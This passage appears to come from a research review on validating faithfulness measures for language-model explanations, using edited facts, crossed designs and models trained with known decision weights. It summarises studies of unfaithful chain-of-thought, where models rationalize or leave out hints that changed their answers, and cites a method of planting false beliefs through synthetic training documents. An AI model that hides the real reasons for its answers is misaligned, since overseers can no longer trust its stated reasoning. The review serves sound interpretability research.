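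The fact-checking result may be largely due to copying, because the faithful explanation almost repeats the edit in the prompt. For the baseball player Satchel Paige, the prompt includes a sentence stating that he "professionally plays the sport hurling", and the explanation is the same sentence with "not baseball" added. Language models tend to give higher probabilities to phrases that have just appeared in their context, so the model could give this explanation a high probability without using the fact to answer the question.

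An experimenter could test for copying by putting the same words into a prompt that denies them, such as "A website wrongly stated that Rihanna is a researcher." If the explanation's perplexity falls as far as it does after the real edit, the check is measuring repetition. The experimenter could also state the fact in different words from the explanation, such as "Rihanna runs experiments in a university laboratory."

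Zaman and Srivastava also tried MEMIT, which edits the model's weights and so leaves nothing in the prompt to copy. This roughly halved Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on fact-checking, as one would expect if copying had produced the near-perfect score. But MEMIT may instead have failed to change those facts, and perplexity alone can't distinguish the two. MEMIT did better than the prompt on analogies and object counting.

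Copying can't be the only influence, because the analogy prompts also contain the words of the faithful explanation, such as "Paris is a city in France." The competing text says that Paris is the capital of France, which is such a common statement that a model may find it more likely whatever the prompt says. A score below 50% could therefore reflect the familiarity of one sentence as well as a failed edit. To remove this effect, the experimenter can measure both texts before and after the edit. Let L be the logarithm of perplexity, a the faithful text and b the unfaithful one:

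shift = [L(b) − L(a)] after the edit − [L(b) − L(a)] before it

Suppose L is 3.0 for a and 2.0 for b before the edit, and 2.2 for a and 2.0 for b afterwards. Text b still has the lower perplexity, so the pair fails the original check. But the shift is −0.2 − (−1.0) = 0.8, so the edit made the faithful text, a, more expected relative to b.

Even a large shift would show only that the model assigns the text a high probability. Claude presumably assigns a high probability to its explanation that it adds by carrying the 1, but that explanation doesn't describe how Claude adds.

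### Whether model-written explanations give the same results

If synthetic explanations are a fair substitute for real ones, a faithfulness measure should do about equally well on both. Zaman and Srivastava tested this by having edited copies of Qwen2.5-7B write their own explanations, of up to 100 tokens, and repeating the evaluation. Diagnosticity was generally higher with synthetic explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that synthetic explanations remain a strong alternative because they are consistent and take few resources to produce.

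The results for individual measures are less reassuring. The table shows diagnosticity on fact-checking, the task where the edits seemed most reliable. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure | Synthetic text, fact in the prompt | Synthetic text, fact in the weights | Model-written text, fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828 | 0.498 | 0.485 |
| Early answering | 0.756 | 0.485 | 0.505 |
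| Adding mistakes | 0.534 | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 | 0.498 | 0.596 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 | 0.493 | 0.510 |

The filler-token test, which did best in the main experiments, is no better than guessing in the last two columns. Even with only 200 questions, chance would rarely move a score by more than about 0.1, so a fall of more than 0.3 needs another explanation. The overall ranking also changed, with paraphrasing first and filler tokens third on model-written explanations.

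The overall comparison could miss this partly because a test for a general shift can overlook changes in opposite directions. With model-written text, the four-task average for the filler-token test fell from 0.68 to 0.50, while the average for paraphrasing rose from 0.49 to 0.58. Such a test also has little power when there are few values to compare. Zaman and Srivastava used a signed-rank test, which cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.125 with four pairs of values, such as one per task.

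Finding no significant difference does not show that two things are equivalent. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference they would ignore, say 0.05, and then show that all plausible differences lie within that margin. An estimated difference of 0.02 with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.14 is not significant, but the true difference could still be large enough to reorder the measures. An interval from −0.01 to 0.04 would support equivalence, though only for the model tested. A result for one model with 7 billion parameters is weak evidence about larger ones, especially as the best measure changed with model size when Zaman and Srivastava tested larger versions of Qwen2.5.

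The model-written explanations aren't a perfect standard either. On analogies and object counting, they often failed to reflect the edit, and the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" don't apply in those cases. Zaman and Srivastava don't report the same problem for fact-checking, where the filler-token score fell furthest. The pattern in the table suggests the test did well on fact-checking only when the prompt contained the fact and the explanation nearly repeated it.

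Synthetic unfaithful explanations can also differ from natural ones. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) produced some by instructing seven models to choose an answer first and then write reasoning for it. They produced others by planting hints that changed a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. They trained simple classifiers to recognize each kind from the model's activations, and tested them on chains that experts had labelled for FaithCoT-Bench. Classifiers trained on the instructed examples did not detect the chains that experts called unfaithful, while those trained on the hint examples detected them for some models, mainly on questions the model had answered wrongly.

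The experts saw only the text, so failing to match their labels doesn't prove that the instructed examples were useless. But Angdembay and colleagues are right to be cautious about these examples, because a model told to rationalize may be in a different internal state from one that rationalizes without being told to, and a classifier can learn to recognize the instruction.

### Whether an edit reaches the fact's consequences

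A model edited to describe Rihanna as a researcher should also give her workplace as a laboratory rather than a courtroom, and it should still give her birthplace as Barbados. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their framework assumes edits generalize in this way. They used perplexity instead of testing this assumption because writing questions about the consequences of every edit would have taken considerable effort.

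Researchers who study knowledge editing call these consequences ripple effects. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives examples from the RippleEdits benchmark. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should give that person's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does. It should also name the new person as the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded the label. Its answer about who Prince's mother is should stay the same. In an example from *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), changing the president of the United States should also change the first lady, but not the country's capital or currency.

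Edits to a model's weights often fail these tests. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits about well-known subjects. On questions that combined the new fact with another fact about the new object, such as the new sibling's profession, 25.6% of answers were correct with MEMIT and 48.2% with AlphaEdit, a newer method. Neither method produced any correct answers when the question referred to the edited subject indirectly, for example as "the founder of Paisley Park Records". MEMIT also preserved only 22% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

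Here too, some apparent successes are copying. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found that 31.9% of the RippleEdits questions in their test set had answers that appear word for word in the edit, so they scored these questions separately. The table shows their results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on questions whose answers should reflect the edit.

| How the model received the fact | Correct when the answer appears in the edit | Correct when it does not |
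|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Statement placed in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |
| Further training of the whole model on the statement | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| MEMIT, better of two versions | 22.5% | 12.7% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |

Further training taught the model to repeat the statement but did not help it draw any conclusions from the statement. PropMEND does better because it trains a second network to adjust each weight change so that the model can also answer questions about consequences. Placing the statement in the prompt, which is close to what Zaman and Srivastava did, worked as well as PropMEND on the harder questions, but the model still got most of them wrong. Liu and colleagues note that many questions concern obscure people about whom the model had learned too little to draw the conclusion. An experimenter should therefore first check that the unedited model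 can supply the other facts a question requires.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested more distant consequences of edits and whether the edits survive a challenge. One false fact was that cakes bake best at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. They asked edited models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also warned the models that they might hold a false belief, or had another model argue against the false fact over four turns.

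A persuasive prompt made a Llama model with 70 billion parameters use most false facts in related tasks, but the model often abandoned them when challenged. AlphaEdit did badly both in related tasks and under challenge. Training on 40,000 invented documents that treated the false fact as true worked best, and the beliefs usually survived the challenges. The exceptions were false facts, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, that contradict basic knowledge.

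For a faithfulness test, the edited model only has to use the fact when it answers the test question, not believe it deeply. The results for prompts are encouraging on this point. But tests that damage a chain of thought make the model continue from altered text, which may lead it to reconsider and drop the edited fact. It would then no longer have the reason that made the explanation faithful. Training on the documents that Slocum and colleagues used would give a more stable model, but each version of a fact would require training a new copy.

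Even if the edited model correctly answered every question about the fact's consequences, that would only show that the fact is available to the model. To show that the fact led to an answer, the experimenter has to compare the model's answers with and without the edit. If the model says Rihanna is a singer before any edit, says she isn't after an edit to her profession, and still says she is after an edit to her birthplace, then the edit to her profession caused the changed answer.

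### Crossing the texts and the models

Even if the edit succeeds, a measure may score the faithful text higher because of its wording. A crossed design tests for this by scoring both texts on both models. For example, model A is the copy that treats Rihanna as a researcher, and model B is the copy that treats her as a lawyer. Text a says she is a researcher, and text b says she is a lawyer.

Suppose a measure scores text a at 0.70 and text b at 0.40 on model A. This could mean that the measure detected model A's reason, or that it scores text a higher on any model. The scores on model B show which is the case.

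| | Text a on model A | Text b on model A | Text a on model B | Text b on model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The measure favours a wording | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| The measure tracks the model | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

Let D be the score of text a minus the score of text b on a given model. Two averages then separate the effects:

preference for a wording = ½ (D on A + D on B)

tracking of the model = ½ (D on A − D on B)

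In the upper row, D is 0.30 on A and 0.26 on B, so the preference for a wording is 0.28 and the tracking is 0.02. In the lower row, D is 0.30 on A and −0.28 on B, so the preference is 0.01 and the tracking is 0.29.

Causal Diagnosticity scores each pair of explanations on only one of the edited models, although most of its tasks could use either. Testing each pair on both models would allow a stricter score, which counts a pair as correct only if the measure scores the matching explanation higher on both. A measure that scores at random would then be right on 25% of pairs, and one that always scores the same explanation higher would be right on none. The analogy task would first need new explanations, because the sentence that calls Paris a city in France is true of both models.

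Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between real models, but those models may have answered for the same reasons. In a crossed design, the experimenter makes the models' reasons differ.

Copying can still produce the favourable pattern. Model A's prompt contains the word "researcher" and model B's contains "lawyer", so a program that only counted the words shared by the prompt and the explanation would appear to track the model. To prevent this, both prompts can contain both words. Model A's prompt would state that Rihanna is a researcher and that reports calling her a lawyer are mistaken, and model B's would state the reverse.

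*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much the choice of control can matter. The prompts claimed that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, which made models choose it much more often. Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction in a model's activations that tracked which option the expert had named. In the strongest case, changing the activations along this direction as the model explained its answer had a clearly larger effect than changing them along a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction found by the same procedure from scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on which option the expert had named, and the comparison with the random direction hadn't revealed this.

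The equivalent mistake with explanations would be to use a random string as the control instead of text b.

A measure can also pick up effects of the text that don't reflect the model's own computation. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compared editing a written reasoning step with patching the corresponding activations in small Qwen3 models answering simple look-up questions. In every condition, editing the text made the steps seem more important than patching did, and the gap was largest on the easiest questions. The models may simply have followed the new wording.

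A good crossed result validates only the measure that produced it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proves that any two of three existing criteria can rank the same explanations differently, so each criterion needs its own crossed test.

### Models with known decision weights

Edited facts provide reasons of a simple kind, and the words for them usually appear in the prompt. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models reasons that appear nowhere in writing. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each decision-maker they drew five random weights between −100 and 100. The decision-maker chose the option with the higher total:

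total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here w is the weight of an attribute and x is the option's value for it, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models had learned. The learned weights had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones.

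In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table shows the correlations between the reported weights and the weights the models used.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after practice in reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

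Common sense can't explain these results, because a random weight is as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones, and the original models could barely guess the weights. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because they made the choices and reported the weights in separate conversations. Practice helped even with choices for which the researchers had set no weights, where the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

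Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may have taught the models both to choose in a certain way and to describe themselves as choosing that way. Their reports would then be accurate even if the models had no access to the process that makes the choices.

The method is useful for synthetic explanations mainly because an experimenter can write them and know how true they are. An experimenter could train two models to give opposite weights to the same attributes, then pair each model with both the explanation that fits it and the one that fits the other model. A measure could not tell the explanations apart by matching their words to the prompt.

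Synthetic explanations need to be worded so that they distinguish a model's general preferences from its reasons for a particular choice. Suppose a model gives natural light a weight of 80 and quiet a weight of 20, and it chooses a flat that beats another by 0.1 on light and by 0.9 on quiet. Light adds 80 × 0.1 = 8 points to the first flat's lead, and quiet adds 20 × 0.9 = 18. The sentence "Light matters more to me than quiet" is then true, but "I chose this flat mainly for its light" is false. A measure that changes the input for this one choice should show quiet as the larger factor, while a measure that averages over many choices may favour light.

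The experimenter should also judge the explanations by the weights the models learned, because these differ slightly from the intended ones. The weights only summarize which attributes matter. Two models with identical weights might compute their choices by different steps, so this method can't validate a measure that is supposed to check the steps.

### Training on constructed explanations

If constructed explanations contain real information about a model, training the model on them might make its own explanations more faithful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) tried this with 7- and 13-billion-parameter Tulu-2 models. The models judged the sentiment of short posts, the relation between two sentences, or the topic of a news headline.

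The researchers replaced each word of the input in turn with a marker and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. For "I hate waking up early", the most influential word might be "hate". From that word they built explanations in three styles:

- Attribution names the word "hate".
- Redaction gives the sentence with "hate" blanked out.
- Counterfactual replaces the word to change the answer, as in "I love waking up early."

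An explanation counted as faithful if editing the input as it indicated changed the model's answer. The constructed explanations passed this test more often than the models' own, but were far from perfect. On the sentiment task, 34.2% of the constructed attributions passed for the 7B model, compared with 12.4% of the model's own. Doi and colleagues therefore call the constructed explanations "pseudo-faithful".

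They trained each model on 50,000 of these explanations. On sentiment, the 13B model's score rose from 0.140 to 0.255 for attribution, from 0.110 to 0.204 for redaction and from 0.303 to 0.595 for counterfactuals. Training on the correct classifications didn't produce such gains, so extra practice at the task doesn't account for them. Some scores on the other tasks didn't improve. For example, the 13B model's counterfactual score for sentence pairs fell from 0.243 to 0.192.

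The gains carried over more reliably between explanation styles than between tasks. Training on sentiment attributions raised the 13B model's attribution score by 0.072 on sentence pairs and 0.044 on headlines, but gains from the other two styles generally didn't carry over to new tasks. Within a task, training in one style usually helped with the others. For example, a model that had learned to name the influential word also got better at rewriting the sentence to change its own answer.

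These results are evidence that the constructed texts contained useful information, since random words would be unlikely to help in a style the model had not been trained on. They are weaker evidence of general faithfulness. The researchers picked words whose removal lowered the model's confidence, then tested explanations in a similar way, by removing or changing words, so the models may have learned how to pass this test.

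Doi and colleagues considered this objection and looked at which words the trained model chose. For sentiment it chose words such as "not", "hate" and "love", and for headlines it chose names such as "Iraq" and "Google", so it wasn't using one fixed list. But almost any sentiment classifier would respond to "hate", so these choices show that the model adapted to the task, not that it learned what influences its own answers.

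Researchers could also run a crossed version, training one copy of a model on words that influenced its own answers and another on words that influenced a different model's answers to the same inputs. If both copies improved equally, the training taught them which words matter in general. Doi and colleagues also leave open whether the trained explanations help an observer predict the model. Testing this would involve a different operation from the one used in training.

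In FaithMATE, Sun and colleagues trained each model only on chains of thought it had written itself. Doi and colleagues could build explanations the model had not written, but only short ones. They note that building chains of thought this way would be hard, because each step has to influence the later steps as well as the answer.

### A protocol, in order

A measure can't be tested fairly until the labels are sound, so researchers should check the labels first. They should choose the texts, the measure and the pass marks using practice questions, and then run the test questions once. Otherwise they may keep adjusting the method until it succeeds by chance. Eftekharizadeh recommends treating a failed control as "not established", since another edit or measure might still work.

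1. Ask the question with the edit, without it, and with an edit to an irrelevant fact. If the edit is supposed to leave the answer unchanged, use a related question on which the edited models should differ. The result counts against the texts if the intended edit has no more effect than the irrelevant one.
2. Ask about consequences whose answers don't appear in the edit, and about neighbouring facts that should stay the same. The labels are unsafe if the model can repeat the fact but not use it, or if the edit has changed the neighbouring facts as well.
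3. Measure the perplexity of both texts before and after the edit, and again with a prompt that mentions the fact only to deny it. If the denial makes the faithful text just as expected, perplexity provides no support for the edit.
4. Score both texts on both models, with the words of both facts in both prompts. If the same text wins on both models, the measure is responding to its wording.
5. Repeat the evaluation with explanations the models wrote, keeping those that state the edited reason, and set the largest acceptable difference beforehand. If the difference exceeds it, results from synthetic texts don't apply to ordinary explanations. If the interval is too wide to decide, the experiment needs more questions or more models.
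6. Repeat the crossed test on models trained to have different decision weights. A measure that succeeds with edited facts and fails here may depend on finding the reason in the prompt.
7. If the texts are also meant for training, compare them with texts built from another model's reasons, and judge the trained explanations by a test that played no part in building them. Equal gains from both sets would count against the claim that the texts teach the model about itself.
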